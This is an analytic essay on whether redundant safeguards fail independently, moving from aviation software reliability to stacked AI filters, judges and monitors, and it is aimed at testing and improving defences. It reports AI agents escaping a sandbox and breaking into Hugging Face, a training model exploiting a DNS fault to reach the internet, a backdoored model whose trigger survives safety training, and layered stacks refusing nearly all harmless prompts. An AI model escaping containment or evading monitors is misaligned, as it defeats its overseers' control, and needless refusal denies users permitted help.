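|---|---|---|---|
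| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 34 years | 5 weeks |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 3,400 years | 10 years |
| 10⁻⁹ | 3 billion | 340,000 years | 1,000 years |

When the fleet retires after thirty years, a record with no failures would support a claim of about 3.3 × 10⁻⁸. One failure during the test would raise the last requirement from 3 billion hours to about 4.7 billion.

Butler and Finelli, in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* (1993), applied this kind of reasoning to computer systems at NASA. They considered a system whose probability of failure on a ten-hour mission must be no more than 10⁻⁹. With ten copies on test, the first failure would take an average of 114,000 years to appear, and with 10,000 copies it would take 114 years. Fault-tolerant systems are so expensive that testers can rarely afford more than ten.

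Programmers also fix the errors that testing reveals, so an analyst might extrapolate from the improvement. Butler and Finelli tried this with a program whose failure probability per input fell from 0.98 after the first fix to 0.0008 after the sixth. If the trend continued, the program would meet the target after 23 fixes. But the errors that remain longest are those that cause failures least often, so testers would need about 340,000 years to find the last of the 23.

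The obstacle is smaller for systems that rarely have to act. If a system receives one input a month and testers can run ten inputs a second, the same target takes 16 days. A flight control computer handles ten or more inputs every second, so testers cannot save time this way.

### Assuming independence moves the problem

Multiplication seems to offer a way out, because engineers can test the channels separately. Butler and Finelli give the example of three versions of a program that vote once a second, each failing on one run in a million. Testers could establish a rate of that size in about five weeks. If the versions fail independently, the probability that at least two fail together during an hour is

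3 × 10⁻⁶ × 10⁻⁶ × 3,600 = 1.08 × 10⁻⁸.

Without the independence assumption, the same test results are compatible with any system failure probability from zero to about 10⁻², which is a million times higher than the estimate that assumes independence. To narrow the range, engineers would have to measure how often two versions fail together. Two simultaneous failures defeat the vote, so each pair's joint failure rate can be no higher than the target for the whole system, and measuring a rate that low would take as long as testing the whole system.

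A shorter test can be misleading. Suppose each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in ten million hours. In a century of testing, each version would fail about nine times, and the chance of seeing no joint failure would be over 90 per cent. Testers might reasonably conclude that the versions were independent and calculate a system failure rate of 3 × 10⁻¹⁰ per hour, more than 300 times too low.

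This also limits what experiments like Knight and Leveson's can establish. Researchers can refute independence if the versions fail together often enough to count, but they cannot confirm it for versions as reliable as an aircraft needs, because such versions would produce no joint failures during any practical experiment.

Butler and Finelli consider independence a reasonable assumption for random hardware faults if the channels have separate housings and power supplies, are electrically isolated and have enough shielding, though nobody can prove or test the assumption. They do not consider it reasonable for design flaws in hardware or software.

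### Can other evidence fill the gap?

Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, asked how much engineers' other knowledge of a system could add to its test results. They used Bayesian statistics, in which an observer starts with an opinion and revises it as evidence arrives.

An observer with no initial opinion who watches a system run for n hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another n hours without failing. Such an observer therefore needs to see a billion failure-free hours before giving even odds on a billion more. An observer who gives even odds on a million hours after a test of only 1,000 must have more or less believed before the test that the system would last a million.

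That belief might come from the development method, but an observer who knows only that a method has succeeded in all ten attempts should put the chance of an eleventh success at (10 + 1)/(10 + 2), or 92 per cent. The same reasoning applies to past projects whose versions failed almost independently. Littlewood and Strigini found that combining several kinds of evidence supports stronger claims, but still not claims that are strong enough.

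They considered 10⁻⁹ a sensible target for a large fleet, but objected that even if a manufacturer met it, nobody would know until the system had been in service for a very long time. One alternative is to avoid needing such reliability from any one system. British nuclear guidelines of the time did not allow anyone to assume that safety-critical software would fail less often than once in 10,000 demands, so separate systems had to provide the rest of the protection.

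Bev Littlewood and John Rushby later proposed a way to avoid measuring joint failures. It requires one channel simple enough that it may contain no errors at all. Engineers estimate the probability that this channel contains *any* error, instead of estimating how often it fails. Whether the channel contains an error does not depend on which input arrives, so the two probabilities can be multiplied. If the main channel fails on one demand in 10,000 and the simple one has a 1 per cent chance of being imperfect, both fail on at most one demand in a million:

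10⁻⁴ × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶.

*Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes the calculation as "pure arithmetic". The hard part is justifying the 1 per cent. An assessor may also be uncertain about both channels for the same reason, such as a doubtful specification. The assessor's two estimates are then not independent, even though the underlying probabilities can be multiplied.

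None of this sets a universal limit on what engineers can claim. Ashmore (2014) argues in *The Utility and Practicality of Quantifying Software Reliability* that software reliability can be quantified in at least one meaningful case, though probably not in every case. Littlewood and Strigini (2011) say in their retrospective, *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, that the limit differs from system to system. Cheaper computing has made very long simulated tests feasible, but engineers then have to ask whether the simulator is accurate and whether it can detect a wrong answer.

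### Redundancy as an argument

John Downer, a sociologist who studies how regulators judge technology, thinks the difficulty goes beyond software. In *When Failure is an Option*, Downer (2009) argues that redundancy is a way to *demonstrate* reliability as well as to achieve it. By multiplying the failure probabilities of redundant parts, a manufacturer obtains a figure far lower than any laboratory could measure. A regulator who accepts that figure must also accept that the parts fail independently, and has no way to measure whether they do.

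One of his examples concerns the Boeing 747-400. The American and European authorities had identically worded rules on separating redundant wiring, but the Europeans interpreted "segregation" more strictly. Boeing had to redesign the wiring late in certification and built the aircraft in two versions. Dissimilarity raises the same difficulty, because someone has to decide which differences count. For example, two channels might have wires of different thickness, or one might use no wires at all.

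Downer also points to the equipment that detects a failed channel and switches to another. It has to be as dependable as the function it protects, but giving it a backup would require another device to manage that backup. Sometimes designers give the job to the pilots instead. Regulators assess the crew separately from the aircraft, so the calculation then omits the uncertainty about switching, although it still exists in flight.

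### When extra channels add risk

The political scientist Scott Sagan made a broader case against relying on redundancy in a 2004 article about guarding nuclear sites. In a passage quoted on the website Farnam Street, he warned that extra components can create a new common-mode failure, and that "independence in theory (or in design) is not necessarily independence in fact". An additional guard, for example, might help a thief.

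His other objections concern behaviour. People who share a responsibility may each assume that someone else will do the work, which Sagan calls "social shirking". They may also take more risks because they feel protected. Downer gives the space shuttle *Challenger* as an example of similar overconfidence. NASA knew that the rubber seals in the booster rockets were a problem, but each seal had a backup, and no failure had yet got past both.

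Downer illustrates the mechanical side with an imaginary aircraft that can fly on one engine. Each engine has a one-in-ten chance of failing on a flight, and one failure in ten is an explosion that destroys the aircraft. Extending his example to other numbers of engines gives:

| Engines | All engines stop, none explodes | At least one explodes | Aircraft lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 9% | 1% | 10% |
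| Two | 0.81% | 1.99% | 2.8% |
| Three | 0.07% | 2.97% | 3.0% |
| Four | 0.007% | 3.94% | 3.9% |

The third and fourth engines raise the risk of an explosion by more than they lower the risk of losing power. According to Downer, Boeing used the same reasoning, with very different probabilities, to argue that its 777 was safer with two engines. An engineer who multiplied only the engines' failure probabilities would miss the explosion risk, compare 0.1² with 0.1⁴, and find four engines a hundred times safer than two.

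The example shows the danger of careless multiplication, but an engineer can correct the error by adding the explosion to the fault tree. An engineer cannot do this for a shared cause that nobody has thought of. In 1982 volcanic ash stopped all four engines of a British Airways 747, which lost height before recovering. The industry had thought the loss of all four engines so unlikely that it taught pilots to treat signs of it as an instrument fault.

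### What defenders claim for the number

The FAA says that numerical values such as the multiplied figure supplement engineering and operational judgment but do not replace it, and it intends them for statistically controllable causes. It also lists eleven design principles in its circular and warns that using only one is seldom adequate. Several do not depend on multiplying probabilities, so they can still protect an aircraft when two channels turn out to share a cause. They include warnings to the crew, limits on the damage a failure can do, safety margins for unforeseeable conditions, and tolerance of errors by designers and mechanics.

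In *Understanding ‘one in a billion’ in aircraft system safety assessments*, John Vincent (2021) defends the method on practical grounds. He recounts that early rules prescribed details, such as how to guard a chain sprocket so that the chain could not jam. This left designers little freedom to use a better idea, and by the 1960s automatic landing systems were too complicated for such rules. With a numerical objective, the authority could specify the level of safety and leave the design to the manufacturer. Vincent describes safety assessment as a set of qualitative processes supported by quantitative methods.

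Even some critics want to keep probabilities. Littlewood and Strigini object when people cite their work as a reason to certify software without numbers. The choice between more testing and mathematical proof, for example, is a question about probability, because it depends on which makes accidents less frequent. Littlewood and Strigini would attach a degree of confidence to each claim, so that a regulator could see when the evidence for 10⁻⁹ was weak.

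### Which claims survive a large common-cause term?

If one failure in a hundred has a shared cause, three of the familiar channels fail together about a million times more often than multiplying their failure probabilities would suggest. The failure condition is then not extremely improbable, but the calculation is still sound for some other uses.

A regulator can still use the number to reject a design. Shared causes normally add to the total, so if separate failures alone exceed 10⁻⁹, the design is very probably inadequate. A figure below 10⁻⁹ does not give the same assurance that the design is adequate, because it leaves out shared causes, which may be the largest term.

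The comparison of designs is less secure than its defenders suggest. Suppose that a manufacturer is choosing between three identical channels and two dissimilar ones, each channel failing at 10⁻⁴ per hour. If shared causes account for one failure in a hundred among the identical channels and one in a thousand among the dissimilar ones, the results for a one-hour flight are:

| Design | Multiplication alone | With shared causes |
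|---|---|---|
| Three identical channels | 10⁻¹² | 10⁻⁶ |
| Two dissimilar channels | 10⁻⁸ | 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

Multiplying failure probabilities makes the identical channels look ten thousand times safer, when they are about nine times more dangerous. A comparison is reliable when both designs have the same exposure to shared causes, such as when they differ only in how often mechanics check a backup.

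The search for weak points is less affected, because minimal cut sets follow from the system's logic, not from the probabilities. An engineer can find a single failure that disables every channel without knowing how often it occurs. But ranking the cut sets by probability can waste effort if the highest-ranked one contributes a millionth of the true risk. The search also has to cover causes outside the diagram, such as maintenance. According to Downer, airlines that fly twin-engined aircraft over wide oceans must assign different people to do the same maintenance job on each engine. That rule addresses the kind of mistake that nearly brought down Eastern 855.

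The FAA's limit of about 10⁻⁵ per hour on an active failure that would be catastrophic after a hidden one is also easier to defend than 10⁻⁹. A hundred units running 3,000 hours each without a failure would be enough to show that an item meets the limit. The limit does not rely on multiplying two small probabilities, although it assumes that the hidden failure leaves the other item's failure rate unchanged.

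### What does a good service record vindicate?

Downer accepts that jetliners have proved about as safe as the calculations predicted. This is the puzzle he addresses in *The Aviation Paradox* (2017), since by his argument nobody should have been able to predict it. He explains that manufacturers change their designs gradually and learn from service, so regulators can judge a new aircraft by the record of its predecessors. In his earlier paper he called the reliability calculations "largely performative", meaning that they satisfy a public expectation of objective proof while regulators rely mostly on experience.

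The records of the airliner with three generators and of the Boeing 787's original batteries give him some support. In both cases failures were hundreds of times more frequent than predicted, but neither 787 battery failure killed anyone, and an aircraft that loses its main generators still has batteries. If individual figures can be that wrong while flying remains safe, other protections must be making up for some of the error.

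Engineers use the calculations to decide how often mechanics must check a backup that could fail unnoticed, and whether a system needs a monitor. Those decisions change the aircraft, so calling the calculations "performative" is too strong. However, we cannot separate the effect of those decisions from that of fail-safe design in the service record.

A service record can test the calculations only in aggregate. Ten years without a catastrophic system failure in the imaginary fleet would support a rate below 10⁻⁷ per hour for all such failures combined, the overall limit from which regulators derived the 10⁻⁹ limit for each failure condition. It would not show that any particular condition met its own limit, and it would apply to another type of aircraft only if the two types were similar enough. Littlewood and Strigini point out that nobody has a convincing measure of similarity for software.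 They also mention American telephone switches, which reportedly met a limit of three minutes' downtime a year until a large outage in January 1990.

Better evidence would come from checking individual assumptions against service data, as the study of the three generators did. Vincent acknowledges that no systematic process does this throughout an aircraft type's life, although investigators may reopen an assessment after an accident. He wants manufacturers to keep updating their safety assessments and to use the operational data that modern aircraft produce. Littlewood and Strigini similarly complain that nobody collects figures on how often software properties that engineers have "proved" turn out to be false.

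Such checks are most needed when a design has few predecessors. In 2021 European regulators planned to apply the 10⁻⁹ limit to electric aircraft that take off vertically and carry passengers over congested areas. If Downer is right about why jetliner predictions succeed, regulators will have to rely more on calculated independence for these aircraft than for a new jetliner, at least until the first fleets have built up a service record.

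## Do AI safeguards that share models or training data fail together?

Developers of AI systems also combine imperfect safeguards, hoping that one will catch what another misses. Dung and Mai (2025), in *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective*, consider ten safety techniques that each fail one time in ten. The probability that all ten fail is 10⁻¹⁰ if they fail independently and 0.1 if they always fail together. Two studies from 2026 measured where real safeguards fall between these extremes. Most of the other evidence comes from tests in which language models answer questions or grade each other's answers, so it applies to safeguards only indirectly.

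### What do the layers share?

A stack may protect a chatbot or an AI agent, which is a model that can run commands and use other software. It has up to five layers:

1. The developer trains the main model to refuse harmful requests, usually by rewarding answers that human raters or another model prefer.
2. An input filter checks each request before it reaches the main model. It may be a list of forbidden patterns or a second language model that classifies requests.
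3. An output filter checks the answer.
4. A monitoring model, often called a judge, checks each action that an agent proposes, such as deleting a database, and allows or blocks it.
5. A human reviewer decides the cases that other layers refer to a person.

A harmful input gets past layered AI safeguards only if every layer misses it, as with an AND gate in a fault tree, so anything the layers share can raise the chance that they all miss it.

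| Shared element | How it could make several layers miss the same input |
|---|---|
| Base model | If a developer adapts one large model into both the assistant and its monitor, the monitor may keep the assistant's blind spots |
| Training data | If the examples leave out a kind of harm, no filter trained on them learns to recognise it |
| Labels written by another model | Every filter trained on the labels can learn the labelling model's mistakes |
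| Specification | If the written policy omits a kind of harm, raters, filters and reviewers who follow it may all allow it |
| Developer | Teams in one company may reuse the same data, methods and assumptions |

A safeguard can even depend on the model it protects. In *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?*, Alotaibi and Ahmed (2026) tested a stack in which two detectors read the main model's internal activations and a third uses the probabilities that the main model assigns to pieces of text.

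### Can training data pass a flaw from one model to another?

Human labels are slow and expensive to collect, so developers often train one model on the output of another. *Chasing Shadows* (2025), a review of research on language model security, warns that a model trained this way can inherit the first model's behaviours, biases and errors. In ten of the papers it covers (13.9 per cent), researchers trained a model on machine-written data without discussing the risk.

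Filtering the training data may not remove the link between models. Cloud and colleagues described subliminal learning in 2025, and *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) summarises their work. The researchers tell a "teacher" model to be obsessed with something, such as cats, and have it continue sequences of numbers. They then train a "student" model on those numbers alone. The student sometimes comes to prefer cats, although the numbers never mention them, so a developer who searched the data for the trait would find nothing to delete. Cloud and colleagues found the effect reliably in OpenAI's GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, and also in a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B.

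The 2026 paper attributes the effect to LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small add-on instead of the whole model. OpenAI gives no details of how it fine-tunes models for customers, so outsiders cannot easily test that explanation on GPT-4o. The cat experiment shows only that a shared trait can be passed on through data that look unrelated to it, not that two filters trained on one model's output miss the same harmful requests.

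In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) trained larger models on labels written by smaller ones, using 12 pairs of models and 15 language tasks. The larger model improved more on tasks where the two had initially made different mistakes, so labels from a similar model seem to correct fewer errors. The correlation between similarity and improvement was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 once the researchers allowed for the difference in accuracy between the two models. None of the tasks involved safeguards.

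### Do alignment techniques fail under the same conditions?

The first layer of a stack, the training of the main model, can combine several techniques. Dung and Mai compared seven, including rewards based on human or AI feedback, debates between models, and direct changes to a model's internal representations. They considered seven conditions under which such techniques might fail, including a sudden jump in what AI systems can do and developers' unwillingness to accept that safety may reduce performance. They tentatively conclude that many of the techniques share failure modes, although the overlap varies a good deal.

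Dung and Mai's analysis is theoretical and leaves out the monitoring of finished systems, so it covers only part of a stack of safeguards. But they also cite a 2024 experiment by Hubinger and colleagues on a model that misbehaved only when its prompt contained a certain trigger. Training with human feedback, fine-tuning on good examples and training on adversarial inputs did not remove the behaviour, even in combination.

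Two techniques with different names can also do much the same thing. Researchers proposed "unlearning", which is meant to remove dangerous knowledge from a model, as a complement to refusal training, but according to Goel and colleagues, later work found the two functionally similar. A developer who counted them as separate layers would probably overestimate the protection they provide together.

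### Do language models make the same mistakes?

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) examined the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. Each question had three wrong answers, so random choice would give 33 per cent. In a second test, of 349 models on 12,032 questions, the figure was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent for random choice.

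On that second set, sharing a developer raised agreement by about 7 percentage points, and sharing an architecture raised it by about 8. More accurate models also shared more errors, even across developers. In the most striking case, Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, though Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated connection between them. A customer who bought both models for diversity would have gained almost none on those questions.

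Their measure does not carry over to filters, because a filter has only two possible answers. Two filters that both allow a harmful request necessarily agree, whatever they have in common. The useful quantity is how often both are wrong, and the similarity measure of Goel and colleagues comes closer to it. For yes-or-no decisions, when the only data are the decisions themselves, it reduces to

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement),

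where two filters "agree" if both are right or both are wrong. Two filters that are each right 90 per cent of the time would agree on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 per cent of inputs by chance. If they agree on 91 per cent, κ is 0.5, and both are wrong on 5.5 per cent of inputs instead of 1 per cent.

Goel and colleagues used the measure, with the models' probabilities included, to compare 130 models on multiple-choice questions. They sorted the models into five groups by accuracy and compared only models from different developers. Models in the more accurate groups made more similar mistakes. Goel's team also had nine models grade 39 other models' written answers to exam-style questions. Every judge gave higher scores to models that resembled it, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. A monitor might similarly approve a harmful action because it would have made the same mistake,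 but neither research group tested that.

### How often do real safeguards miss the same input?

Yang (2026), in *Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer*, directly counted joint misses by safeguards that check an agent's actions. The test set had 1,119 written actions, 560 of which should be blocked. One safeguard was a list of 174 rules that match patterns in the action's text. The other four were language models acting as judges, three from Anthropic and one from OpenAI. The table gives results for four pairs and counts a referral to a human as a catch.

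| Pair | Each alone misses | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, observed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules and Claude Opus | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |
| Rules and Claude Sonnet | 13.4% and 17.0% | 2.3% | 1.8% |
| Claude Haiku and Claude Opus | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Claude Opus and Claude Sonnet | 10.5% and 17.0% | 1.8% | 8.8% |

Multiplying miss rates works well for estimating how often the rules and a judge both miss a case, but badly for two judges. Opus missed 49 per cent of the cases that Haiku missed, nearly five times its usual rate. The rules missed 12 per cent of the cases that Opus missed, slightly below their usual rate.

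Yang converts each result into a number of independent layers:

equivalent layers = ln(joint miss rate) ÷ ln(miss rate of a typical layer in the stack),

where the typical rate is the geometric mean of the individual ones. For Haiku and Opus this is ln 0.052 ÷ ln 0.105, or about 1.3. Two judges thus do the work of 1.3 independent ones. If a referral to a human counts as a miss, any two of the judges are worth 1.2 to 1.4 layers and all four together 1.65. The rules with one judge are worth 1.9 to 2.1.

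The result for the rules is less general than it looks. The developers had tuned the rules on one of the three collections of actions and patched them after testing on the second. On the third, which covers cloud services and other areas outside the rules' design, the rules missed 52.9 per cent of the harmful cases. At that rate, even rules that failed independently of the judges would let through about half of the harmful cases the judges missed. Yang also tried 558 risky code snippets from another research team, most of which every layer missed. On these, the pairs of rules and judges were only about halfway between failing together and failing independently. Yang detected no dependence between the rules and the judges on the main data, but a formal test did not establish that they were independent. The study did not include actions adapted to exploit weaknesses that the layers share.

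In the same experiment, Yang requested Claude Opus 5, but an older version, Opus 4.8, answered 50 of the 112 batches. For 36 of those, the only sign of the substitution was the model name recorded with each call. An operator who paired Opus 5 with Opus 4.8 for diversity could have had the same model in both layers for part of the run without noticing.

Neither of the 2026 studies included human reviewers as a layer, though reviewers can greatly change the miss rate. One of Yang's judges referred 47 of the 560 harmful actions to a human. Its miss rate would be 1.4 per cent if a reviewer stopped all 47 and 9.8 per cent if nobody reviewed them. A reviewer who relied on the judge's summary of each case might repeat the judge's mistakes, much as Eastern's two mechanics both trusted the same tags.

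### Shared flaws or hard inputs?

Two judges may miss the same action because they share a flaw, or because the action is hard for any system to recognise as harmful. Eckhardt and Lee showed that difficulty alone can make separately written programs fail together. The joint miss rate is the same either way, but the remedy differs. If the flaw comes from a shared base model or data set, replacing one judge may help. If the input is hard for every language model, another language model will probably miss it too, and the safeguards need a different method or more information about the case.

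A correlation between two layers cannot separate these explanations. Yang rated the difficulty of each case by how many of the *other* layers missed it, then looked for joint misses beyond what difficulty would explain. Difficulty accounted for 32 to 62 per cent of the excess joint misses, depending on which layers supplied the rating and how referrals were counted. However, the layers that supply the rating are mostly language models, so a flaw common to all of them would look like difficulty.

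Yang also tested for one possible shared flaw, difficulty detecting commands disguised by encoding or indirect wording. Two judges both missed these commands less often than they both missed other cases, though the numbers were small.

Alotaibi and Ahmed put seven safeguard layers around Vicuna-7B, a small open model from 2023 with weak safety training. They ran an automated search for prompts that would draw out harmful answers to 100 requests, three times against each layer separately and three times against the unprotected model, to measure how difficult the requests were without safeguards. Two runs against the unprotected model succeeded on many of the same requests, with an average correlation of 0.62. The correlations between pairs of layers ranged from 0.49 to 0.65, except for pairs that included the strongest layer, which had much lower correlations. No pair of layers failed together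 detectably more often than two runs without safeguards.

Controlling for how readily the unprotected model complied with each request removed 71 per cent of the association between safeguard layers. On Llama-2-7b-chat, which has stronger safety training, it removed only 34 per cent. The share explained by this factor therefore depends on the model, and the 71 per cent figure should not be applied to other systems.

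In the same experiment, Alotaibi and Ahmed also ran every layer on one set of 800 prompts. Two layers had a correlation of exactly 1 because neither blocked any prompts and both passed on the main model's answers. This correlation could be mistaken for a complete common-mode failure, but comparing each layer with the unprotected model reveals such cases.

The best way to separate the explanations would be to replace the suspected shared element and keep everything else fixed, for example by building the same filter from two different base models and running both on the same inputs. Alotaibi and Ahmed acknowledge that they did not do this in their experiment. Changing only the shared element is also hard because, as Goel and colleagues point out, nobody has a reliable way to make a model less similar to another without making it less capable.

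Comparing different pairs of models on the same inputs is a practical substitute. Kim and colleagues found that models from the same developer share more errors than models from different developers, and difficulty common to all models cannot by itself explain that difference. However, the pairs may differ in other ways, and some questions have one wrong answer that any model is especially likely to give.

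### Does diversity reduce joint misses?

The best evidence for diversity comes from mixing methods. For each of the four possible groups of three judges, Yang counted the harmful actions that all three failed to stop but an extra layer would have stopped. Across the four groups, the rules would have stopped 86 in total and a fourth judge 22. If referrals to a human count as catches, the totals are 31 and 21.

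A layer can become more accurate without becoming more useful. An additional set of rules for cloud services cut the rule layer's miss rate from 13.9 to 11.1 per cent, but stopped none of the actions that the groups of judges had let through. On the cloud collection, all four judges had already caught every additional case that the new rules caught.

Choosing judges from different companies helped much less. Yang added a model from a third company, DeepSeek, and ran it on 431 of the harmful actions. Pairing it with any of the other judges gave the equivalent of about 1.3 layers, almost the same as two judges from one company. Similarly, in the question-answering studies, changing developers reduced shared errors by only a few percentage points. Goel and colleagues add that using a different model architecture may not be enough either. In Nogueira and colleagues' programming experiments, mixing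 models also reduced shared failures but did not eliminate them.

Combining different kinds of safeguards does not guarantee that they fail independently, as Alotaibi and Ahmed's stack shows. Its seven layers included filters, detectors inside the model, a safety instruction and a vote over altered copies of the prompt. The strongest layer was a guard model, a separate language model trained to classify harmful text. The table gives the share of harmful requests for which the search on Vicuna-7B succeeded.

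| Stack | Best single layer | Estimate from layers tested singly | Assembled stack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six layers, without the guard model | 65% | 47% | 57% |
| All seven layers | 3% | 2% | 2% |

The estimate in the third column is the share of requests on which every layer failed when the researchers tested each one alone. It accounts for layers failing on the same requests, but it was still too low for the six-layer stack. When the researchers assembled the layers and searched against the whole stack, more than half of the predicted improvement over the best single layer disappeared. They also tested four pairs of layers, and no pair did better than its stronger layer alone.

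When the guard model was included, it provided nearly all the protection, but its measured strength depended on how the researchers tested it. A second search method, using about a thirtieth of the effort, got past the guard model on 19 per cent of attempts, compared with 3 per cent for the first method. Both main models are small and date from 2023, and Alotaibi and Ahmed do not claim that the results hold for the largest current systems.

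Stacking also caused more harmless requests to be refused. Vicuna-7B alone refused 8 per cent of 100 harmless prompts. When the seven layers were tested separately, 60 per cent of the prompts were refused by at least one of them, but the full stack refused 83 per cent. Two of the layers change how the main model generates its answer, so the combination caused refusals that no layer had caused alone. On another set of 400 harmless prompts, the full stack refused 398.

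## What would an independence analysis of stacked AI safeguards look like?

A developer could analyse a safeguard stack much as aircraft engineers analyse redundant channels. It would calculate how often the whole stack would fail if the layers were independent, then look for anything that could make them fail together. It could also count joint failures directly, because AI safeguards fail far more often than aircraft computers do.

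Take an imaginary assistant that answers questions and sends emails. It has an input filter, an output filter and a monitoring model. All the figures for this stack are invented. Each safeguard misses 1 per cent of harmful inputs, so if they fail independently the joint miss rate is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10⁻⁶,

or one in a million. Now suppose that one miss in ten has a cause that all three safeguards share, such as a kind of harm that was missing from their training data. The beta-factor formula then gives

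(0.9 × 0.01)³ + 0.1 × 0.01 ≈ 10⁻³,

or one in a thousand. If users send a million harmful inputs a year, about a thousand get through instead of one. By Yang's measure, the three safeguards do the work of 1.5 independent ones.

The developer has several ways to improve this stack, and they are far from equally effective:

| Change | Joint miss rate |
|---|---|
| None | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
| Add a fourth safeguard that misses 1% and has the same shared cause | 1.0 × 10⁻³ |
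| Halve every safeguard's miss rate, with one miss in ten still shared | 5.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Add a fourth safeguard that misses 30% but shares nothing with the others | 3.0 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Rebuild the monitor so that it shares nothing with the filters | 1.1 × 10⁻⁵ |

The fourth safeguard that misses 30 per cent helps much more than the one that misses 1 per cent, despite failing thirty times as often. Dung and Mai similarly argue that researchers should often prefer a technique whose failures are uncorrelated with those of other techniques to a more dependable one that tends to fail alongside them. The difficulty is that a developer would have to justify the claim that the less reliable safeguard "shares nothing" with the others.

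### Which layers multiply?

Miss rates multiply only if every layer examines every input. In some systems that developers describe as layered, most inputs never reach the later layers.

OpenAI, for example, has described its layers of safeguards in some detail. In July 2026 its agents escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running untrusted code, and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* (2026) lists the three safeguards OpenAI now relies on. Alignment makes a harmful action less likely, security limits what the model can reach, and monitoring detects trouble.

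The monitoring has layers of its own, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents*. Small classifiers read the model's internal activity and flag anything suspicious. A reviewing model then examines the agent's reasoning and use of tools, and if it is suspicious too, an investigating agent reconstructs what happened. People come last. As a fault tree, simplified, the arrangement looks like this:

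```
Agent causes harm outside its sandbox  [AND]
├── Model attempts an unauthorised action
├── Sandbox fails to contain it
└── Monitoring fails to stop it  [OR]
    ├── Classifiers miss it
    ├── Reviewing model clears it
    ├── Investigating agent clears it
    └── People respond too late
```

The monitoring layers sit under an OR gate because a mistake at any of them is enough to let the action through. If the three automated layers each missed 1 per cent of the harmful actions that reached them, they would together miss

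1 − 0.99³ ≈ 3 per cent,

which is worse than any one of them alone. What this design multiplies is the rate of false alarms. If each layer passed on one harmless event in ten, only one in a thousand would reach a person. That is a good reason to build it this way, since people cannot review everything, but nobody should count the layers as separate chances to catch the same action.

There are two exceptions. OpenAI sends the reviewing model a random 5 per cent of the activity that the classifiers clear. Employees' use of its coding agent, Codex, and runs that train its most advanced models by reinforcement learning (trial and reward) go to the reviewing model without passing through the classifiers.

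Multiplying the failure probabilities could be valid at the AND gate, where the sandbox and the monitoring are separate defences. In a September 2026 incident, the monitoring worked when the sandbox failed. A model in training used a faulty DNS setting (DNS is the internet's address book) to get past the network restrictions and reach the live internet. Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training* reports that monitoring flagged the breach within 15 minutes and that a person began reviewing the alert three minutes later. One incident is very little evidence of how often the two defences would fail together.

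### How to count joint misses

To measure the joint miss rate, the developer collects inputs known to be harmful and runs each one through every layer, even if an earlier layer blocks it. Ordinary operating logs are a poor substitute because they don't show what the monitor would have done with a request the input filter blocked, and an input that gets past every layer may leave no sign that anything went wrong.

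A test of the imaginary stack on 100,000 harmful inputs would give roughly these counts:

| Inputs missed by | If independent | If one miss in ten is shared |
|---|---|---|
| A particular safeguard | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| A particular pair | 10 | 108 |
| All three | 0.1 | 100 |

Tests of single safeguards would give the same result in both columns. Only the joint counts would differ, and the difference would appear early in testing. With 10,000 inputs, the developer would expect ten joint misses instead of the 0.01 that independence predicts. Ten misses would put the joint rate between about 0.5 and 1.8 in a thousand, with 95 per cent confidence.

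Supporting a low rate takes much longer. By the 3/n rule, the number of harmful inputs needed is:

| Claim: joint miss rate below | Inputs, if none gets through | Inputs, if one gets through |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 300 | 470 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3,000 | 4,700 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 30,000 | 47,000 |
| 1 in a million | 3 million | 4.7 million |

Yang's set of 560 harmful actions could not have supported a claim below about one in 190, even if no action had got through.

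Running three million tests is practical if the developer starts with the safeguard that takes the least compute and passes on only the inputs it misses. In the imaginary stack, the output filter would then receive about 30,000 inputs and the monitor about 3,200. This measures the joint miss rate, but not how often each later layer would miss if tested on all the inputs.

Finding three million harmful inputs is harder. A developer could have a language model reword 3,000 requests a thousand times each, but a filter that recognises one version will usually recognise most of the others, so the test would provide much less evidence than three million separate inputs. The labels matter even more. If the model that labelled the filters' training data also decides which test inputs count as harmful, any kind of harm it fails to recognise will get past every filter, and the test will leave out the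 joint misses that matter most.

OpenAI's 5 per cent sample has a similar limit. Each problem the reviewing model finds in the sample represents about twenty in the traffic that the classifiers cleared, so the sample is a good way to estimate what the classifiers miss. But it cannot reveal problems that the reviewing model also misses.

Replaying a known incident avoids this problem because the developer already knows the right answer. OpenAI replayed the Hugging Face activity through its new monitoring, and Business Today reports that an alert reached the security team about 30 minutes after the agents left the sandbox. In the original incident, the agents broke into Hugging Face's systems more than 30 hours later. The result is encouraging, but OpenAI strengthened the monitoring after studying this incident, so a fairer test would use incidents that the designers had never seen.

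### Common mode analysis for a safeguard stack

Counting shows how often the layers fail together on the inputs that somebody thought to test. Common mode analysis can find weaknesses that the test set lacks. The Certification Management Team suggests a worksheet with five columns: the independence principle, the area where one error could defeat it, the possible effects, the source of the error, and an evaluation of the protection with any exposure that remains. Adapted to the imaginary assistant, with some columns merged, it might begin like this:

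| Independence principle | Shared element and possible error | Protection | Residual exposure |
|---|---|---|---|
| The output filter catches harmful answers to requests that the input filter missed | One model labelled both filters' training data and treats a type of fraud as harmless | People relabel a random sample | Mistakes that people also make, and harms too rare to appear in the sample |
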